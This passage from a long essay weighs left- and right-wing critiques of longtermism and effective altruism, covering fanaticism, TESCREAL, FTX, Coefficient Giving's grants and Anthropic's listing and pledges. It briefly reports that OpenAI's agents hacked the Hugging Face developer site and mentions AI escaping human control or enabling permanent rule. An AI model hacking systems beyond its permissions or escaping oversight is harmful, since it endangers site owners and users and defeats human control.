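Longtermists can answer that existential risk will fall steeply once humanity gets through its present dangerous period. If it falls close to zero, the expected number of future lives is again huge. But the argument then depends on a forecast that humanity will stay safe for thousands of centuries, for which nobody has much evidence.

### Torres on atrocity and climate change

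In *Against longtermism*, a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" and mentions having published a book in its favour four years earlier.

In a companion essay of the same year, Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres imagines MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point when 10¹⁴ lives are still to come. By Greaves and MacAskill's own arithmetic the buttons are worth the same, so they would have to toss a coin. Torres expects this to appall readers, and many will be appalled. Even some effective altruists who disliked the essays thought it a strong objection that saving a life matters more than creating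 one.

Torres's more serious claim is that such calculations could excuse atrocities. The Aeon essay uses an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in which the head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon that has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's reasoning literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany. Using Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing the threat would save ten billion lives in expectation (10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶), far more than the roughly 84 million people who live in Germany.

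Effective altruists replied that the president would be making a mistake even by longtermist standards, since a nuclear attack on Germany could easily start a larger war and raise the risk of extinction. That is true, but it makes the wrongness of killing 84 million people depend on side effects. A better reply is to reject the fourth premise as a complete guide to action and hold that some acts are forbidden however good the expected result. Balwit points out that longtermists have written about this themselves. They have published several papers on "fanaticism", the tendency of tiny probabilities of vast gains to outweigh everything else, and Bostrom was among the first of them to warn against letting expected value alone decide. Häggström himself supports longtermism and resented Torres's use of his example.

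Balwit also appeals to the character of longtermists, many of whom give to charity and avoid meat. This argument was weak because gentle people have often held dangerous doctrines, and it looked weaker a year after she made it, when the cryptocurrency exchange of one of the movement's largest donors collapsed in fraud. Crary acknowledges that many longtermists oppose extreme measures but says they offer "frighteningly few safeguards". Longtermists can adopt a rule against doing harm as a safeguard, but the rule doesn't follow from the four premises, so they could drop it and still be reading the argument correctly.

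Balwit's complaint about selective quotation is stronger. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but leaves out the start of the sentence, "For standard utilitarians", and Bostrom is not one. Torres also quotes his description of a collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next line, where Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both that collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad. These omissions make Bostrom sound much more callous than he was. Restoring the missing words does less to defend the reasoning, because Balwit agrees that a significant number of longtermists are utilitarians, and the conclusion about priorities still applies to them.

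Most of Torres's evidence on climate change concerns how longtermists rank it against other risks. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates a one in 1,000 chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe and a one in ten chance that artificial intelligence will. Bostrom expects economic growth to far exceed any economic losses from warming. Torres replies that rising seas may displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050, and argues that a doctrine that gives them almost no weight will naturally attract billionaires who can buy their own way out of danger.

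Balwit argues that a longtermist can believe climate change won't permanently end civilisation and still think it is worth fighting, just as we can distinguish a murder from a genocide without condoning the murder. She also says that longtermists were asking where the next dollar would do the most good. When she wrote, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work, and governments and companies were spending hundreds of billions, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. She thinks nearly all longtermists would want society to spend much more on the climate than it does.

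This answers the charge of indifference, but not Crary's objection to the remedies in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). She observes that Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements on emissions, all of which governments could pursue under present economic arrangements, and never seriously consider that those arrangements might have to change. She also questions Ord's ranking. He thinks environmental damage would threaten humanity mostly indirectly, by causing political instability that makes other disasters more likely, and Crary asks why that should make it less urgent. It shouldn't if his figure leaves out the indirect risk. If the figure includes it, she would have to dispute the figure, which is a guess either way.

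### Justice between rich and poor countries

Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist who later oversaw grants in the field, wrote in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in rich countries innovate and produce more, so saving them affects the future more. Torres says this reasoning supports white supremacy, and Crary cites the passage as part of what she calls a racist strain in longtermism.

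Balwit answers that Beckstead gave both lives the same intrinsic value, and that other things are not equal, because donations go much further in poor countries. As a graduate student on about $20,000 a year, Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty. So the passage is poor evidence of how longtermists spend money or of what Beckstead felt about anyone. But a narrower form of the left-wing complaint still holds. Rich countries are more productive partly because of colonial conquest and unequal trade. Beckstead's calculation doesn't account for how that difference arose, so a past injustice becomes a reason to save its beneficiaries first, even if other reasons outweigh it.

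Crary thinks no better calculation could supply this. She denies that anyone can assess a society from a neutral standpoint, so she regards the debate about whether extra happy people improve the world as empty and refuses to take a side. She dismisses it too quickly, because couples deciding whether to have a child and governments setting population policy face a version of the question whatever philosophers decide. But her argument does explain why she also rejects Singer's alternative from within effective altruism. Singer doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment. He argues that if we do, helping people out of poverty and into school is about as likely as anything to improve the future, and that if we don't, it will still have been worth doing. Crary thinks this only returns us to a charity that leaves unjust institutions alone.

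She adds that environmental, anti-racist and Indigenous movements were fighting for a liveable future long before anyone in Oxford coined the word "longtermism". Balwit largely agrees about the history and mentions the constitution of the Iroquois. She argues that longtermism is new in its timescale of millions of years and its choice of risks.

In Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023), the sociologist Linsey McGoey blames arrogance and naivety at elite universities, together with billionaires' money, for what she considers reactionary and often racist defences of inequality. She borrows the criticism from Karl Marx, who held much the same opinion of British moral philosophers. She opens with a 1996 email in which Bostrom called Black people less intelligent than white people, and for which he has since apologised. The email is ugly,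 but it has no bearing on whether reducing the risk of a pandemic is a good use of money. McGoey's contribution is to ask why rich universities and donors found this philosophy so appealing, a question that the published replies to Torres hardly address.

### TESCREAL and the argument from ancestry

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru extended the critique from longtermism to a group of seven doctrines. They call the group TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) explains the terms. Transhumanists want to use technology to re-engineer the human species, and the Extropians were their first organised movement, in the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect self-improving machines to push technical change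 beyond our comprehension. Cosmists hope that people will merge with technology and upload their minds. The Rationalists gathered around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to help people reason better.

Torres calls these a bundle because each grew out of earlier ones, the same people shaped several of them, and each includes the hope that technology will bring about a utopia in space. In Torres's view, people who fear that AI will kill everyone and people who want to build it as fast as possible disagree within a shared worldview. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profits, but thinks profit alone cannot explain the race to build AGI.

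The academic version appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that the ideas behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. This thesis rests on a distinction between two waves of eugenics, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, while second-wave eugenicists put their hopes in biotechnology. The two waves are linked. Julian Huxley, an early advocate of transhumanism, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and Bostrom has listed the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children among existential risks.

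An idea's origins do not show that it is false. Balwit notes that doctors once experimented on prisoners of war, and that nobody rejects medical trials for that reason. Gebru and Torres could answer that their claim is not only about origins, since they hold that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists survive in the movement to build AGI. If so, the history can help us decide where to look for prejudice, but the evidence has to come from what people now say and build, and it will differ greatly from person to person.

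The TESCREAL acronym makes this harder to see. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that it can be useful to outsiders but objects that it treats people who hold one of its ideas as though they held them all. Truthdig's definition is loose, since anyone "linked to" more than one of the seven ideas counts as a TESCREAList. A Rationalist who gives a tenth of her salary for malaria nets would qualify, even if she had no interest in space or immortality. The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of AGI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation. It may help explain why both men think AGI matters so much, but not why they disagree about whether to develop it.

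In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can properly test a system with a specific purpose but not one that is supposed to do everything. This argument does not depend on history, and many people who worry about extinction would agree with it. Yudkowsky would draw a more drastic conclusion from it than Gebru and Torres do.

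In a June 2025 essay for Truthdig, Torres argued that when Silicon Valley's ideologues say they fear "extinction", they mean something different from what the public understands. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves and MacAskill count as human any descendants of comparable moral status, including machines. Under those definitions, AI could replace every living person without causing human extinction. In another Truthdig essay that October, Torres accused Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda in their book on the dangers of AI.

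Anyone who asks for public money to prevent extinction should say whose extinction they mean. The ambiguity also weakens the longtermist case for AI safety on its own terms. If the machines that replaced us went on to have good lives, the astronomical number of future lives might not be lost, and the victims would be the eight billion people alive at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone now living would die, which would be a catastrophe whatever either man hopes for afterwards.

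### Counting only the living

The case for reducing these risks can be made without counting future people. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If a programme cut the risk of extinction this century by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 820,000 of them in expectation (0.0001 × 8.2 billion). At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 to save a life with malaria nets, saving that many people would cost about $4.5 billion. A programme that achieved the reduction for less would save more expected lives per dollar than the nets. At $200 million a year, longtermist donors would take more than 22 years to spend $4.5 billion.

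These figures somewhat overstate the case for the programme. Many people alive now will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, and nets mostly save small children, who have more years to lose. The bigger uncertainty is whether any amount of money can buy a 0.01-point reduction in risk. No trial will settle that, and a given project could have no effect, or even increase the risk if research meant to make AI safe also speeds up its development. But critics who ask effective altruists to take unproven political campaigns seriously can't dismiss this estimate merely because it is a guess.

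Several left-wing objections no longer apply if we count only people alive today. Nobody then has to accept that creating people is as good as saving them, or want to settle the galaxy. A death from heat in Bangladesh counts as much as a death from rogue AI, so climate change is no longer negligible. The calculation in Häggström's example also reverses, because a one-in-a-million threat to 8.2 billion people amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, too few to justify killing 84 million people to prevent them.

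Torres could accept all of this. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that human extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involved, and that these alone are very strong reasons to prevent it. The main disagreement between Torres and an effective altruist who counts only the living is therefore factual, since Torres doubts that AI is likely to kill everyone.

Restricting the case to people now alive could also justify taking more risk with AI. They will all die anyway, so if advanced AI could greatly lengthen lives, a person who ignored future generations might accept a considerable risk of extinction to get it sooner. Bostrom has compared living people's prospects if they have normal lifespans, if AI greatly extends their lives and if AI kills everyone. Longtermists have an additional reason to wait because they also count future generations, and in this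 respect their doctrine is more cautious.

Other objections from the left don't depend on future people, so this change doesn't answer them. Crary's complaint that longtermists take existing institutions for granted applies equally to someone who wants to save 820,000 people now, and so does the question of who chose the probabilities. A count of deaths also leaves out some of what the left fears most. A company or government might keep advanced AI under perfect control and use it to rule everyone else permanently. Balwit includes permanent global totalitarianism among the existential risks, but it could happen without killing anyone and so add nothing to the 820,000.

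## Philanthrocapitalism and the money behind AI safety

Much of the research on AI risk, including some estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, depends on a few very rich donors. Left-wing critics call this philanthrocapitalism, meaning large-scale giving run on business principles by people who made fortunes in business. Matthew Bishop and Michael Green popularised the word as praise in a 2008 book, but critics such as McGoey use it to describe the power that such giving confers.

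Critics combine four charges that need different evidence. They say that the money comes from harm, that it gives donors power nobody voted for, that much of it returns to the donors' own circle, and that the people who fund AI safety profit from AI. A donor can be guilty of only one. For example, an heir who gives a slave trader's fortune to the state is giving tainted money but gains no power from the gift.

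### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Torres (2026) argues in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that effective altruism produced Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student, in 2012 and persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried traded at the Wall Street firm Jane Street, worked for MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism, and then founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research and the exchange FTX. By September 2022 his Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, had committed about $160 million, mostly to longtermist projects.

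That November, customers began withdrawing their money because of a report that Alameda's assets consisted largely of a token FTX had invented. FTX couldn't pay them, because it had passed their deposits to Alameda, and about $8 billion was missing. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and he is serving 25 years in prison.

Crary, Gruen and Adams, who edited the 2023 anthology, called the harm predictable. Bankman-Fried's comments before the collapse give this some support. In early 2022, Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to take it repeatedly. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2 per cent (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), so after ten rounds the expected value is up by 22 per cent.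 But the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Someone willing to take that bet may well take similar risks with his customers' deposits.

MacAskill answered that effective altruists had stressed honesty and ordinary moral constraints for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused his customers' money, he had ignored this advice. MacAskill could cite passages in his own book against doing harm to achieve good results. This is a fair defence of the principles. Fraud was also a terrible bet even by Bankman-Fried's standards, since it destroyed far more money than the Future Fund ever gave away.

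It is a weaker defence of the leaders' conduct. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several of them, including MacAskill, about him years earlier. Torres adds that they repeated the story of his modest life while he flew on private jets and lived in a $35 million penthouse. Investors and journalists believed him too, but unlike the leaders, they had not presented him as a moral example. So the risk of relying so heavily on one man's fortune seems to have been predictable, though it seems too strong to say the same of the fraud itself.

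### Power that nobody voted for

After FTX collapsed, the movement depended even more on Coefficient Giving. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors provided over $200 million in 2025. That was about a fifth of the year's total.

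The organisation also decides quickly. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work explains that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the official who investigated it. The team approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. This speed is an advantage if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, but it alarms people who think the public should make decisions about such a technology.

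In response, Alexander Berger, the chief executive, told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win a majority of votes. The political theorist Rob Reich, otherwise a critic of big philanthropy, argues similarly in *Just Giving* (2018) that foundations can try long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid.

Berger's answer is convincing for caged hens and Congolese children, who cannot vote in American elections, but less convincing for AI, where the public can speak for itself. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports a Politico poll which found that 63 per cent of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Berger also expects that regulators may later hire experts whose training his grantees paid for. These may be the best people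 available, but private donors will have influenced who counts as an expert before any public body chooses whom to hire.

Global health depends on the same donors. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a rise from the $175 million planned seven months earlier. Coefficient Giving made the increase because it expected more money later, much of it dependent on "some extremely volatile assets", presumably shares in AI companies. The announcement calls the increase a one-off surge and admits that the later money may never arrive, so a health ministry can't plan around it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) accepts part of the criticism, saying that the field should depend less on any single funder, "including us". In September the organisation set up a $165 million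 fund to help governments cope with cuts in foreign aid, partly by moving essential health services onto their own budgets, an aim to which Clough and Deaton would have little reason to object.

### Jacobin's account of where the money goes

Jacob Davis thinks most critics have spent too long arguing with effective altruism's principles. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), he accepts that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better use of money than many charities. He objects that EA, judged by where its money goes, mainly maintains an insular subculture around the technology industry. His main evidence is Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending as listed in the *EA Grants Database*, a website that collects the grants funders publish. Coefficient Giving's own reports give somewhat different figures.

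| 2025 | Jacobin | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| All grants | about $840 million | over $1 billion |
| Long-term and existential risk | nearly $490 million | $416 million ($351 million for AI safety, $65 million for biosecurity) |
| Global health | about $150 million | over $400 million, including farm animals and American housing reform |

On Davis's figures, 58 per cent of the money went to long-term and existential risk and 18 per cent to global health and development. His total is too low, as Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports more than $1 billion. The difference may arise because a database of published grants omits unpublished ones. Coefficient Giving's own categories leave almost $200 million unexplained. Long-term risks received between about 42 per cent of the total, if none of that money went to them, and about 60 per cent, if all of it did. Davis's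 58 per cent is plausible but near the top of this range.

His figure for global health is harder to compare. The $400 million reported in Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) covers sickle cell tests and lead poisoning, but also chicken welfare in Europe and taller apartment buildings in California. Few people would call the apartment buildings global health, so Davis can reasonably use a narrower category. But he draws a conclusion about the whole movement from one funder. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025, which is more than Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety, although Coefficient Giving provided some of that money.

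The figures were also out of date when Davis published them in November 2026. By then, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year, about as much as it had promised for GiveWell's recommendations. In August it made its largest grant ever, $212 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which together with $64 million from GiveWell will fund about 90 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). GiveWell estimates that the nets will prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death. The largest AI safety grant was $160 million, for a new research organisation. These grants make it hard to argue that Coefficient Giving cares only about other effective altruists, unless the surge in health spending does turn out to last only one year.

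Davis's criticism of the AI half of the budget is stronger. He describes many conferences, think tanks and fellowships that pay a self-selecting community to study AI risk. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more money, including for higher salaries, because AI companies compete for the same staff. In his letter, Berger praises a training programme that began with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and now brings several hundred people a year into AI safety. He discloses in a footnote that his wife has worked there since December. Jacobin also reports that Manifund, which raises money mostly for AI safety, hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and was convicted for her part in the fraud.

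But a project can benefit people other than those it pays. Donations for cancer research go to oncologists who know one another and attend the same conferences, yet people don't conclude from this that oncologists have forgotten their patients. If AI safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophe, everyone benefits. Davis therefore needs to show that the research doesn't work, or that the people in this circle are too insular to notice when it doesn't.

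There is reason to worry that money and personal ties discourage criticism within AI safety. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July, and Epoch AI, which measures the progress of AI models. Some people at these organisations have friends at the AI companies or may hope to work there, and future donations may come from the companies' staff. A critic inside the field would be criticising most of its employers. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* includes a participant's complaint that AI safety can feel like "a cutthroat tournament", and that the belief that time is short can override any other principle, including equality.

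### Tractable, neglected, or neither

Effective altruists choose causes that are important, neglected and tractable (extra resources would make progress). Davis leaves open whether AI safety is important but argues that it is neither neglected nor tractable. He says there is a growing consensus that nobody has a robust technical plan for safe AI or is likely to have one soon.

This sets the wrong standard for tractability. Nobody has a complete plan for ending cancer or poverty either, and a donor needs to know whether the next million dollars would help. Coefficient Giving claims that it would, because by early 2025 better AI models had made safety experiments easier and the field was short of money and staff rather than promising research. It therefore raised its technical grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million. But the funder is judging its own programme, and it has no measure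 of success like the one it uses in global health, where it now aims to buy a year of healthy life for about $100. Still, the lack of a technical plan might be a reason to spend more on regulation, which Davis's argument doesn't rule out.

Davis argues that the problem is not neglected, citing Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as concerned with safety and that investors valued at about $1.5 trillion in November. But a valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, and spending on safety is a separate and much smaller sum. Even the cash Anthropic raised was far less than its valuation. It sold about 956 million new shares at $83, raising some $79 billion before fees (Anthropic 2026). Coefficient Giving's entire AI safety budget for the year is little more than 1 per cent of that sum. In *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), the head of Manifund estimated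 that the world spends between 100 and 1,000 times as much on AI as on making it safe.

Davis argues more persuasively that much safety research also improves the product. Companies have learned to train models on human feedback and to inspect their reasoning, and both have made the models more capable without solving the problem of control. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to pay for this research, and a donor who pays for it may be subsidising them. Many effective altruists share this worry. It counts much less against grants for independent investigations of a company's failures, because the company won't profit from them.

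### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledge

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. They therefore held about $140 billion and would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. The $112 billion is about 270 times what GiveWell granted in 2025. Many employees also have shares to give, though most cannot sell or donate the bulk of them until the spring.

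The charge that these donors profit from what they warn about is true on its face, and the pledge only partly removes the conflict of interest. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would shrink the founders' promised gifts by $11 billion. A founder deciding whether to support a law that would slow the whole industry has a selfish reason to oppose it. He also has an altruistic reason, which is stronger the more he has pledged, because the law would cost the world's poor a great deal of money.

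Anthropic's own giving is similarly tied to the company's value. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5 per cent of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing valuation, to a fund that it wholly owns. The board may add 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic rules out using these shares for lobbying or political donations, which removes one obvious abuse. But the public's share grows only if Anthropic does, and Anthropic decides which public needs the fund should meet.

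Coefficient Giving has dealt with the conflict more simply for its own investments. Under an October 2026 policy, any equity it gains by investing in AI or biosecurity companies goes directly to the Against Malaria Foundation. The policy doesn't affect what its donors own.

Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and thinks the billions of dollars coming from it should worry everyone, given what the movement did with Bankman-Fried's money. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* in The New Republic, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth and an antisocial oligarchy. "Hoarding" is an odd word for people who promise to give away four-fifths of their shares. It will become fair if they break that promise, and Giving What We Can's experience with much smaller pledges suggests that somebody should check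 whether they keep it.

The usual reply is that the fortunes exist anyway, and giving them away is better than keeping them. Singer told Pollard that the new money was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to affect extreme poverty. Since the founders already have the shares, he is surely right, and a socialist who would rather tax them can agree as long as there is no such tax.

Effective altruists helped create these fortunes, which weakens the reply that the money would exist anyway. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and FTX invested about $500 million in it in 2022. 80,000 Hours spent years sending talented people into AI safety, and some of them went to work at AI companies. Effective altruists therefore can't treat the fortunes as a given, just as MacAskill couldn't keep arguing that another banker would have done the same damage. Whether they did wrong depends on whether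 Anthropic has made AI safer or has mainly sped up the race, and effective altruists disagree about that.

### The attack from the right

In September 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism for nearly the opposite reason. The Department of War (the Pentagon) posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would stay dominant in AI. Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called their ideology dangerous. In Forlini's account, opponents of regulation were trying to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

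The left says EA provides cover for the AI industry, while the administration treats EA as an obstacle to it. Both can be partly right, since the movement includes people who build AI and people who want to stop them. The administration's hostility is at least some evidence against the claim that EA money only serves the companies.

Conservatives also have a philosophical objection. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), which first appeared in the magazine Compact, complains that effective altruists regard a parent's special love for a daughter as an evolutionary defect. Srinivasan makes a similar argument about the grieving friend but, unlike these critics, she also asks what the victims of austerity have in common with the poor elsewhere.

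### Socialists who fear AI

Left-wing writers also disagree about whether the danger is real. Gebru, Torres and others have argued that talk of extinction flatters AI companies by making their products seem almost godlike, and that it distracts people from harms such as surveillance and exploited labour.

The journalist Garrison Lovely rejected that choice in his essay "Can Humanity Survive AI?", which Jacobin published in January 2024. He takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he blames the danger on companies competing for profit, a conflict he sums up as "capitalism versus humanity". A company that slows down to make its systems safe falls behind one that doesn't, so even executives who are afraid of the technology keep building it. The same pressure leads companies to neglect bias and workers' rights, so Lovely sees people worried about present harms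 and people worried about extinction as natural allies.

This argument is more socialist than Davis's, and in one respect stronger, because it explains why private generosity is unlikely to be enough. A donor can pay for research but can't make a company use it if its rivals won't. The argument doesn't explain everything, because governments competing for military power have reasons to race even without shareholders.

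In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction crowds out other concerns, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which they continued to take more seriously. This is some evidence against the claim that existential risk diverts public attention, but it doesn't apply to budgets, since Coefficient Giving can't spend the same dollar on both existential risk and immediate harms.

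Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, has moved closer to Lovely's position. In 2025 he said that the fear of humans losing control of AI was not science fiction, and he appeared in public with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who warns that it could wipe out humanity. That December he called for a halt to building new AI data centres, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a law to impose one until Congress had passed safeguards. Sanders talks at least as much about jobs and the billionaires who own the industry as about extinction. He doesn't want those billionaires to decide, as owners or as donors, how safe AI must be.

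A government that agreed with him would have to do much of what Coefficient Giving now pays for. Berger told Smith that the government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff, and he thinks philanthropy must build up expertise until governments are ready to regulate. A socialist can reply that $1 billion a year is a trivial sum for the American government, which could raise it by taxing AI companies and pay its own experts properly. It hasn't yet done so, and independent researchers who want to examine AI systems still get much of their money from people who became rich in technology.
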